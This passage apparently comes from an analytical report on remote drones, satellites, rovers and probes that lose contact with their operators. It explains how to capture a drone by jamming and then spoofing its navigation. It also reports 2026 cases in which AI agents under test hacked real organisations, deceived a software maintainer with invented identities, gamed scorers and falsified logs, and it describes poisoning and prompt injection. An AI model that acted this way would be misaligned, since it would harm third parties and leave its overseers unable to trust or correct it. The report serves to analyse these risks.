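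Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than a control link. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A one-watt jammer 10 kilometres from a drone delivers more than 10,000 times as much power to a simple receiver. An enemy who jams the control link can therefore also jam the satellite navigation that the drone needs to fly home.

### From a jammed link to a captured drone

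A navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. If a signal arrives a millionth of a second late, the measured distance to that satellite is wrong by 300 metres. Most civilian signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them.

To capture a drone this way, an attacker first jams the control link, which starts the lost-link procedure and stops the pilot from seeing or correcting what follows. He then jams satellite navigation until the receiver loses the real signals and begins searching for them. If he now sends false signals slightly stronger than the real ones, the receiver may lock on to the false ones.

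The attacker does not need to know the drone's commands, because once the link is cut, the autopilot flies to a predictable destination, its home base, without a pilot. He only has to falsify the drone's position. Suppose the base is 60 kilometres east of the attacker's airfield. If the false signals always put the drone 60 kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot will calculate that it has reached the base when it is above the airfield, and will land the drone there intact.

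Feeding a drone a false position is difficult. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an attacker cannot forge, though he may be able to record and rebroadcast them. Many drones also carry an inertial unit, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and needs no outside signal. Its estimate might drift by 2 kilometres an hour. An attacker who kept the false position within that drift would need 30 hours to build up an error of 60 kilometres. To work faster, he would have to rely on the software accepting a sudden jump in position after a period of jamming.

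In 2012, University of Texas researchers made a small helicopter dive, showing that false signals can move a drone that has a civilian receiver. Landing a drone intact at a chosen place is harder, because an error of a few metres in height can wreck it. An intruder in the control station, like the intruders in spacecraft ground systems described earlier, could simply order the drone to land.

Designers can program a drone not to land when its satellite and inertial positions disagree, or to compare the ground below with stored pictures. Either check can fail even without an attack. A drone that stays in the air because its positions disagree will eventually run out of fuel, and a camera may find nothing to match over open sea or fresh snow.

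### Drones that stray without an enemy

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. Instead of returning to its airfield as it should have, the helicopter flew 23 miles towards Washington at 17,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure. The admiral responsible for defending American airspace later said he had been considering whether to shoot it down.

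The Air Force did shoot down one of its own drones in September 2009, an armed Reaper that was heading for Afghanistan's northern border after operators lost control of it. Neither this incident nor the Fire Scout one involved an outsider, so both count as loss of operational control. The Fire Scout came back because the link started working again, not because of anything the helicopter did on its own.

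According to Air Force figures that *The Washington Post* published in 2014, the Predator drone had about five serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, the newer Reaper about three, and the F-16 fighter about two. The newspaper examined reports on more than 400 major accidents to American military drones since 2001. In more than a quarter of them, operators had lost the link around the time of the accident. Pilot error, mechanical defects and the drones' poor ability to detect other aircraft or bad weather were also common. A lost link did not necessarily cause the accident, since a failing power supply can disable both the radio and the engine.

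These figures cannot show how often enemies bring down drones, because American accident statistics exclude damage from direct enemy action. If investigators do not recognise jamming, they may record its effects as a communications fault. Predators and Reapers also spent most of their flying hours in that period over countries where opponents had no air defences or powerful jammers.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

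On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. Four days later it showed a nearly complete aircraft on television, with banners hiding the underside. American officials said that operators had lost control of the drone and that nothing indicated hostile action.

An Iranian engineer gave *The Christian Science Monitor* a different account that month. He said that specialists jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then sent false navigation signals that made it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said the damage to its underside came from a difference of a few metres in height between the landing site and the base.

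The account describes a workable method, but it is hard to believe in full. Iran said it had recovered the aircraft near Kashmar, about 800 kilometres from Kandahar, where journalists had photographed Sentinels. An inertial system drifting by 2 kilometres an hour would take more than two weeks to build up an error that large. For the account to be true, the drone must have accepted a sudden jump of hundreds of kilometres in its position, or had no working inertial check. It must also have accepted civilian or rebroadcast signals, although a secret military aircraft would be expected to use encrypted ones.

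The cause of the loss remains unknown, and the condition of the aircraft is weak evidence either way. A landing under false guidance would have left it largely whole, but an autopilot that kept the wings level after the engine failed might have done the same. Iran could also have jammed the link and then benefited from a fault in the drone's lost-link procedure. The United States had reason to deny a successful attack and Iran had reason to claim one, and neither has published flight data.

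### Drone losses in Ukraine

The best-known estimates of drone losses in Ukraine come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation. In November 2022, RUSI reported that Ukraine had lost about 90 percent of the drones it used between February and July. Quadcopters survived about three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones about six. In May 2023, RUSI put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and emphasised the role of Russian electronic warfare, with at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front. In early 2025, it estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

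The researchers relied on interviews with Ukrainian personnel and, for the 2022 figures, on data from Ukraine's General Staff. The headline numbers do not separate jamming from gunfire, pilot error and broken parts. The people who supplied them often could not have distinguished these causes, because a pilot whose screen turns to static has little evidence to show whether a jammer, a hill or a loose antenna is responsible.

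Even so, the loss rate is far higher than in peacetime. If a quadcopter flies for 20 minutes at a time and survives three flights, its owner loses one drone per flying hour, while the Reaper has about one accident per 30,000 hours. Cheap quadcopters also break down far more often than Reapers. But faults would have to cause nearly all of the losses to be the larger hazard at the front, which is implausible when the enemy jams and shoots at the drones every day.

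From 2024, Russia and then Ukraine avoided jamming by using large numbers of drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio noise doesn't affect them. But the spool adds weight and limits the range to tens of kilometres at most, and the fibre can snag on a tree or break, usually by accident rather than because of an attack.

Another method uses the pilot's link for most of the flight and onboard software for the end. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest and the ground may block the signal to a low-flying drone. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her work draws on interviews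 with Ukrainians who develop and use such systems, not on a controlled trial.

By 2026 both sides were also steering drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A Starlink terminal points a narrow beam at the sky, so a jammer on the ground has trouble drowning out the signal the terminal receives. According to The Counteroffensive's *How Elon's satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster*, Ukraine could send Russian drones off course by disrupting their navigation, until Russian pilots began flying them live over Starlink. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) describes Russian videos of such drones hitting targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front.

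In early February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals, which disconnected every other terminal in the country without jamming. Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, The Insider reports, though the blackout may have been only one of the reasons.

Russia attacked Starlink satellites' ability to receive signals. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, who describes a Russian system on six trailers that sends powerful noise up to a passing satellite. He says one system can affect up to 20 square kilometres, a circle about 5 kilometres across, so Russia would need a great many of them to cover the whole front.

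### A speed limit from the provider

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian operators began losing contact with drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. A soldier quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) said his unit first suspected the weather, although ordinary Starlink still worked. By morning the unit's other Starshield terminals had stopped too. It warned other units not to take off, but some had already lost drones.

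Somebody had limited the speed at which a terminal could stay connected. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* reports that connections initially failed at speeds as low as 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour, and later above 100 miles (160 kilometres) an hour. A commander told *The New York Times* that his units had lost more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped almost all operations for three days. Many of the drones fell from the sky, so any lost-link procedures they had did not save them. Slowing down might have restored the connection, but only if the drones could fly that slowly and their programmers had foreseen a speed limit.

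The first reports disagreed about who was responsible. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) attributed this claim to two American officials and a Western official. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied ordering them, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that Washington had known in advance, according to Vanguard's *Elon Musk ordered reduction in Starshield services for Ukraine* (2026). Sources then told *The Wall Street Journal* and CBS News that Musk had made the decision, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.

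Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) reports that Musk later confirmed ordering the restriction, saying Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using Starlink for offensive strikes. Serhii Sternenko, an activist with ties to Ukraine's defence ministry, disputed this reason, saying any terminal that worked on the move already had to be on a special list and connected to Starshield.

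Musk's admission contradicts his earlier statement and matches what the later sources said, so the immediate cause is reasonably well established. It is not well established whether anyone in the government agreed to the limit beforehand. El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine* relays one source's claim that Musk spoke with Trump and other senior officials before imposing it.

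Under the definitions used here, the restriction counts as an external attack, because someone outside the Ukrainian chain of command deliberately cut off the drones' support. The label fits awkwardly, since SpaceX did not break into anything and Musk described the order as enforcing a contract. For the operators, the effect was the same as jamming, except that there was no jammer to find and destroy.

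Starlink had also failed by accident in July 2025, when an internal software fault took the service down. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote at 22:41 that it was out along the entire front. Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene* reports that he announced the problem was over by 1:05.

| Loss of the satellite link | Cause | What lost contact | Duration |
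|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Software fault at the provider | Terminals along the whole front | More than two hours |
| February 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX blocked unapproved terminals | Russian forces' terminals | Indefinite |
| 2026 | Russian jamming from the ground | Up to 20 square kilometres per jammer | As long as the jammer works |
| October 2026 | Order by the provider's owner | Starshield terminals above a certain speed | At least a week (reports differ) |

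The jammers affected the smallest area. A fault or a decision at the provider caused a common-mode failure across a whole army, whether or not anyone meant harm. The decision lasted much longer than the fault, because SpaceX's engineers wanted to repair the outage, whereas the owner had set the limit deliberately.

The wider military effect is harder to measure. According to Cybernews, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, calculated that Ukraine intercepted about 74 percent of Russian jet-powered drones from 14 to 24 October, down from 77 percent before. If so, the number that got through rose from 23 to 26 in every hundred, a 13 percent increase. Results vary too much over ten days of fighting to prove that the speed limit caused this drop of three percentage points. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*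 (2026) reports another ISW assessment, based on two sources in the Ukrainian military leadership, who said the disruptions were causing more drone losses and forcing commanders to cancel missions.

### Cars that wait for an answer

A machine can also be cut off from help while its link is working. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo later said that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some stopped in the road while they waited, adding to the congestion. Waymo had its fleet pull over and park.

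A queue of this kind lengthens the contact gap quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Adding staff helps, but a company that hired enough for the worst hour of the year would usually be paying most of them to wait.

No outsider was involved, so this was a loss of operational control, and again a common-mode failure. Stopping is usually a safe response for one car, much as safe mode is for a spacecraft, but many cars that stop together can block a street. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduced its dependence on contact by letting the cars decide more for themselves. A designer could also let a jammed drone decide more for itself,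 but this is more dangerous if the drone is carrying explosives.

### What the Pentagon requires of a weapon out of contact

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Without a link, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But the directive does not require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact, as long as it can still do what the commander intended.

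The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was more explicit than the 2023 version. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves when communications were degraded or lost. Such weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version omits that sentence, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies a similar limit. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would count as an autonomous weapon, and in most cases three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

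The directive's definition of failure covers both accidents and attacks. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, cyberattacks, supply chain tampering, jamming, spoofing and decoys. It aims to make unintended engagements acceptably rare, and explicitly states that this does not mean never engaging targets. It doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles such as the RQ-170 reconnaissance drone.

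On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, and calls for a broader definition that treats the software connecting sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgement.

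Outsiders can't easily tell how well the existing rules work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. A congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which were tools rather than weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from. Without monitoring, though, a repeated mistake could go unnoticed even after contact returned.

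### Does autonomy defeat jamming?

Supporters of autonomy argue that an enemy can't stop a drone by jamming a link it doesn't need. Critics reply that autonomy replaces the risk of attack with the risk of an error that nobody can correct. Each argument holds for some kinds of autonomy, depending on which decisions the drone takes over from its pilot.

A drone that finds its way home by comparing the ground with stored pictures is harder to jam or spoof, and its mistakes usually result only in the loss of the drone. Software that follows a target the pilot has marked adds a moderate risk, because it may switch to a similar vehicle nearby, or a child may walk into view in the last few seconds. Letting the drone choose its own targets removes the need for a link, but one software flaw may then cause every drone running that software to make the same wrong choice.

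An invented example shows how rare such errors need to be. Suppose jamming stops 50 of every 100 piloted drones but only five of every 100 with onboard guidance. If each drone costs $1,000, the guidance saves $45,000 per 100 flights. If it also causes one additional wrong strike per 100 flights, a strike that does more than $45,000 of harm outweighs the saving, and killing a bystander does far more harm than that. With one additional wrong strike per 10,000 flights, the threshold is $4.5 million. An army would also count the value of the extra targets it hits, which may far exceed the price of the drones, so it may accept an error rate that the people living near those targets would not.

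Nobody has published an error rate for these weapons in combat. An owner can count the drones that don't return, but a drone that attacks the wrong target without a video link destroys itself and leaves no recording. Reports from Ukraine are therefore much better evidence that onboard guidance works despite jamming than that it attacks the right target.

An enemy who knows that jamming makes a drone rely on its own camera can also exploit that autonomy, by jamming the drone and placing a painted decoy, or someone else's vehicle, where the camera will find it. An operator with a working link might notice the trick. The 2012 directive's rule against choosing new targets without contact would limit the damage, but it would also let the enemy win that engagement by jamming.

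## Does the balance change when an AI system makes the decisions?

A drone that picks its own targets usually uses a neural network to do so, a program trained on examples instead of built from rules that engineers wrote. Lunar Trailblazer's fault protection consisted of rules, so an engineer who read them carefully could have found the wrong voltage limit. Nobody can check a neural network by reading it, because each decision depends on many numbers set during training, sometimes billions. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes the resulting choice for deep-space missions. Engineers can certify software that follows fixed rules, but it copes badly with surprises. Learned software can do more, but it is hard to prove that it will behave as it should.

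Testing can only partly make up for this. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that engineers cannot fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on Earth. Tests in orbit are expensive, and a mistake there could cause a collision. They add that the usual scales of technical maturity assume human controllers, whose values and understanding of context a machine does not automatically share.

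### Mistakes a learned system makes by itself

A learned system pursues whatever its designers reward, and they may forget to reward something they took for granted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. The Petrel, the imaginary survey vehicle, could fail in the same way. If its designers rewarded only the area of seabed it mapped, it might learn to skip its calls to shore, because surfacing takes time away from mapping.

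Another danger is that the system meets a situation unlike its training data. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first successful test in orbit of a learned attitude controller, aboard InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulation on the ground. Neural networks tend to do well on cases within the range they trained on and badly outside it, so the team varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia, which measure how strongly it resists turning, by up to 15 percent. If a part broke off in orbit and changed those moments by 40 percent, the satellite would be outside the range the controller had trained on.

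InnoCube's controller worked well in repeated manoeuvres, but its designers gave it little freedom. A separate program compared the satellite's readings with fixed limits and could switch the controller off at once. Unsupervised experiments lasted at most 15 minutes. The team had begun with live tests during passes over the ground station and used the results to retrain the controller on Earth. These tests are good evidence that a controller can move from simulation to a real satellite, but weak evidence about how one would behave after months alone.

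A system that keeps learning after launch may also drift away from the behavior its designers tested. Suppose a rover treats any ground it crosses without getting stuck as an example of safe ground. It crosses a firm crust over loose sand and learns that crust is safe. It then tries thinner and thinner crusts until one breaks and it sinks into the sand, even though each lesson was correct when the rover learned it.

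*Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation* (2026) describes adapting a model aboard the SpIRIT satellite with data from the mission. To make the change easier to audit, the team compared the old and new versions on the same images. This comparison would help with the rover only if the images included thin crust and somebody on Earth looked at them before the next drive.

### Mistakes that outsiders cause

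An attacker can plant a weakness in a learned system by poisoning its training data, a form of supply-chain compromise. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a program to recognise American road signs and added altered pictures to its training set. The program worked normally on ordinary signs but usually misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. An ordinary test would have missed the weakness because it would not have included the sticker, just as it would miss an implant that waits for a trigger.

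Attackers can also mislead a system without tampering with it, by changing what its sensors detect. In 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent stuck three small markers on a road, and a Tesla's driver-assistance system steered towards the oncoming lane. An attacker has to put the markers where the machine's sensors will detect them, which is easy on a battlefield and possible at a harbour entrance, but on Mars would require another machine nearby.

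Systems built on language models have a further weakness, because they receive their orders and the material they work on in the same form. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document or web page, and the model may carry it out as if its owner had given it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, describes an attempt to do this in its *Incident Report*. During tests in July 2026, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) tried to plant such instructions where other automated systems might read them.

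Authenticating the command link does not protect against misleading sensor data or hidden instructions, because neither needs to arrive as a command. An outsider has few opportunities to feed either one to a probe that reads only its own instruments and authenticated messages from its owner, but a drone over a city or a software agent on the internet constantly takes in material from strangers.

One defence works against both internal mistakes and outside interference. Shojaei proposes a control system in which a small language model turns orders into a formal planning language, while a separate, verified program, called a shield, guards the learned part. The shield can block an unsafe command whether it came from poor training, poisoned data or a hidden instruction. However, it can enforce only the limits its designers thought to include. Designers who forgot to require regular calls in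 the Petrel's reward might also forget to require them in the shield.

### An AI-planned route on Mars

In the most prominent use of a language model in planetary exploration so far, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the model on Earth to plan routes for the Perseverance rover on Mars. They used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. It analysed pictures from a Mars orbiter and data on the slope of the ground, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Perseverance drove 210 metres along the planned route on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres along another two days later, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

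Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the model built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised it. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They also made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the human planners adjusted the route there.

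Between waypoints, the rover still chose its own path, using navigation software that can steer around obstacles but cannot plan far ahead. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that shows human planners why the rover chose one path over another. Such records help engineers find bad choices that happened to do no harm.

Two drives are far too few to establish how reliable the method is. A planner whose routes failed three times in four would still succeed twice in a row about 6 percent of the time. These routes had also passed a simulation and a human review. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve planning time. That would let people plan more drives, but they would still see a mistake before the rover acted on it.

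A rover that planned the same route on board could start without waiting for Earth. But if it misjudged the sand, it would find out only by driving into it. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free, even though people had planned its drives.

### AI models in orbit

Some satellites now run language models on board. On 16 April 2026, JPL software interpreted pictures aboard YAM-9, a satellite built by Loft Orbital. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) calls this the first demonstration in orbit of a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, which can run on limited hardware (Human Progress, *A Satellite Just Learned to Find Things on Its Own*). The satellite identified and described features without input from the ground, and operators could give it tasks in ordinary language (ScienceAlert, *This AI Satellite Can Identify What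 It Sees From Space*).

Previously, operators who wanted a satellite to look for something new had to write command sequences and test and send new software. Telling it what to look for in a sentence is quicker, but it would be quicker for an intruder too. Someone could also send hidden instructions through the camera by painting words on a large roof, if the model followed them. The letters would have to be several pixels high, so they would be tens of metres tall if each pixel covered 5 metres of ground. A wrong description of a picture wastes an observation, but it could do lasting damage if the satellite turned or fired its engine in response.

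Simpler systems still have final control on some of these satellites. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) presents software that saves a model's progress so that the model can resume after the satellite's main systems shut down the computer it runs on. In tests, the software completed the work up to about four times as fast, and it kept making progress across real shutdowns in orbit. The main systems' ability to shut down that computer limits the damage from a faulty or hijacked model, as long as the satellite can operate without the model.

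Giving a language model control of a whole spacecraft is still experimental. Maranto (2024) tested this in *LLMSat* with simulated missions in the space-flight game *Kerbal Space Program*. The models of the time performed worse as missions became more complex, although better prompting and a careful choice of how much authority to give them helped. Models have improved greatly since, so those results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Maranto's reason for trying still applies, because a probe in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus would have little or no contact with Earth.

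### Agents that attacked other people's computers

No AI system with sole control of a distant machine has a public record of failures long enough to study. The closest evidence comes from software agents on Earth, which in 2026 repeatedly did things their operators had not intended.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for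 a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, so the models treated real computers as part of the exercise. One older model continued even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

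AISI found similar behaviour in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. This is the same fault as the boat-racing program's, in a more dangerous setting, because the agents were trying to complete their assigned task and nobody had told them not to deceive people.

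In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be outsiders using its model for spying. The company announced this in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used the model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They broke into a small number of those organisations, as Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

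| Event | Scale | For whoever ran the model | For the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets | Misuse by outsiders | External attack |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Six runs, three organisations breached | Loss of operational control | External attack |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents | Loss of operational control | External attack |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Ten runs, attempts mostly unsuccessful | Loss of operational control | Attempted external attack |

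OpenAI's loss of control was an external attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had to defend itself as it would against human intruders, though some people may hesitate to call a program's act deliberate. A survey of what went wrong at both companies would record this one event under both hazards. The damage to Hugging Face also belongs in OpenAI's equation for faults, because harm from loss of control includes what the machine does to others.

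### How far the incidents apply to remote machines

These agents ran on computers that their operators could reach and switch off. In several tests, the developers' usual safeguards were disabled because the testers wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and that they did not break out of the test environment. A probe's controller would have a different task and could reach far fewer computers belonging to other people.

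A probe's failure rate therefore cannot be estimated from these incidents. Agents took unsanctioned action in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. The rates differ partly because AISI also counted unsuccessful actions and used a single difficult exercise with open internet access for all its runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

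The time before anyone noticed is more instructive. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and staff stopped them within about an hour of finding out. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only in late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Even with a fast connection, the contact gap lasted days in one case and months in the other. Distance would add a further delay after discovery, and the machine's owner would have less information to go on.

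At least 20 percent of the Hugging Face agents that Wijk and colleagues examined also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and, in the cases the investigators saw, not people. But someone investigating a lost probe may have only its log. A controller that could edit the log would make a bad decision as hard to recognise as a well-hidden attack, so the log needs to be protected from the controller.

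The agents also tended to fail together. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined it. They were copies of a few models with similar tasks, so what persuaded one tended to persuade the others. An owner who put the same model in every machine of a fleet would risk a common-mode failure, even if each machine worked perfectly alone. Stricter security around the agents may not be enough to prevent this as they become more capable, according to researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

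Impossible tasks were part of the reason AI systems misbehaved at OpenAI and in some of AISI's runs, although AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when a proper solution was available. Impossible tasks matter for remote machines because damage can make a reasonable task unachievable. A rover with a broken drill cannot collect the sample it was sent for, and its designers would want it to report this and wait. One of Maranto's three simulated scenarios gave the model an unachievable goal, which is a sensible test for any system that will work alone.

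### Help for attackers and defenders

AI also makes it easier to learn how to attack a spacecraft. In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Pultarova quotes space security engineer Andrzej Olchawa, who says that interpreting a spacecraft's data and commands used to require studying thousands of pages of technical documents. A language model can now process the documents and write the necessary software for someone with little expertise. The group that commanded ISEE-3 in 2014 had to work out its old command format from documents by hand.

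There is some evidence that attackers use this help. OpenAI and Microsoft revealed in 2024 that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. That was preparation, and Clémence Poirier, who counted the cyber operations of 2025, told Pultarova that she knew of no AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system. Researchers at CR14, an Estonian centre that runs cyberattack exercises, think an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years, but there are no past cases to check this forecast against.

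A language model can give an attacker knowledge but not a 70-metre antenna, so it does little to help an outsider command a probe at Mars by radio. It helps much more with breaking into the ground segment, where the attacker could use the owner's antenna, and with attacking satellites in low orbit.

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. Security companies used AI to find the flaws described earlier in NASA's ground software and communication security, and NASA could then repair them. But Pultarova reports that many older satellites still in use have no cyber protection. Finding flaws faster in those satellites mostly helps attackers.

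Suppose that, for the imaginary probe in the earlier worked example, AI lets attackers make twice as many attempts and succeed twice as often. Final attacks rise from 0.01 to 0.04 a year, and faults become the larger hazard only when the contact gap exceeds about 16 days, instead of 2.2. If an onboard AI system also fixes half of the faults that would otherwise get past the fault protection, faults cause at most 0.025 losses a year, and attacks are the larger hazard at every contact gap.

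That result assumes that the AI system never makes a decision that destroys the probe. If it made one such decision every 50 years on average, its mistakes and the remaining faults would together overtake attacks at a contact gap of about 16 days again. An owner would need around 150 machine-years without a fatal decision to be 95 percent sure that the true rate was lower than one in 50 years. No learned controller in space has a record close to that long, so the effect of AI on the balance is still unknown for probes with long contact gaps.

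### Machines that nobody can correct

A probe sent to another star would be too far away for timely help from Earth throughout its working life. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so operators would wait about eight and a half years for a reply from a probe there. A probe passing the star at a fifth of the speed of light would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes. Nearly every fault that its own software could not fix would become permanent before help arrived.

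Outsiders would have almost as little access to the probe as its owner. A radio signal from Earth would reach it about 30 billion times weaker than at Mars, and a probe built without a command receiver could not receive commands. Attackers would therefore have to act before launch or soon after it. A successful implant or poisoned training set would then be as permanent as a design mistake.

Some proposals involve probes that mine asteroids and build copies of themselves. If every probe built one copy in each generation, a single probe would have more than 130 billion descendants after 37 generations, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way by the lower estimates. An error in an early copy would pass to a large part of this population.

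The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how much copying error a self-reproducing molecule can tolerate, and the same reasoning applies to a probe's stored design. Suppose the design has L bits, each bit has a chance u of being copied wrongly, and an intact probe makes σ times as many copies as the average faulty one. Intact designs persist only if:

*σ × (1 − u)^L > 1, which for small u means that u must be less than about ln(σ)/L*

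For a design of 10 billion bits and a σ of 2, the limit is about one wrong bit in 14 billion. Above that rate, errors accumulate faster than the failure of faulty probes removes them. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2015), Axel Kowald argued that this build-up could explain why nobody has found self-copying probes from other civilisations.

Storing spare copies of the design can greatly reduce these errors. If each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a trillion, well below the limit. With seven copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in the expansion to 130 billion probes is about 5 percent. These figures assume the copies fail independently. A flaw in the program that counts the votes would affect all seven, and voting doesn't stop a worn machine tool from making slightly worse tools.

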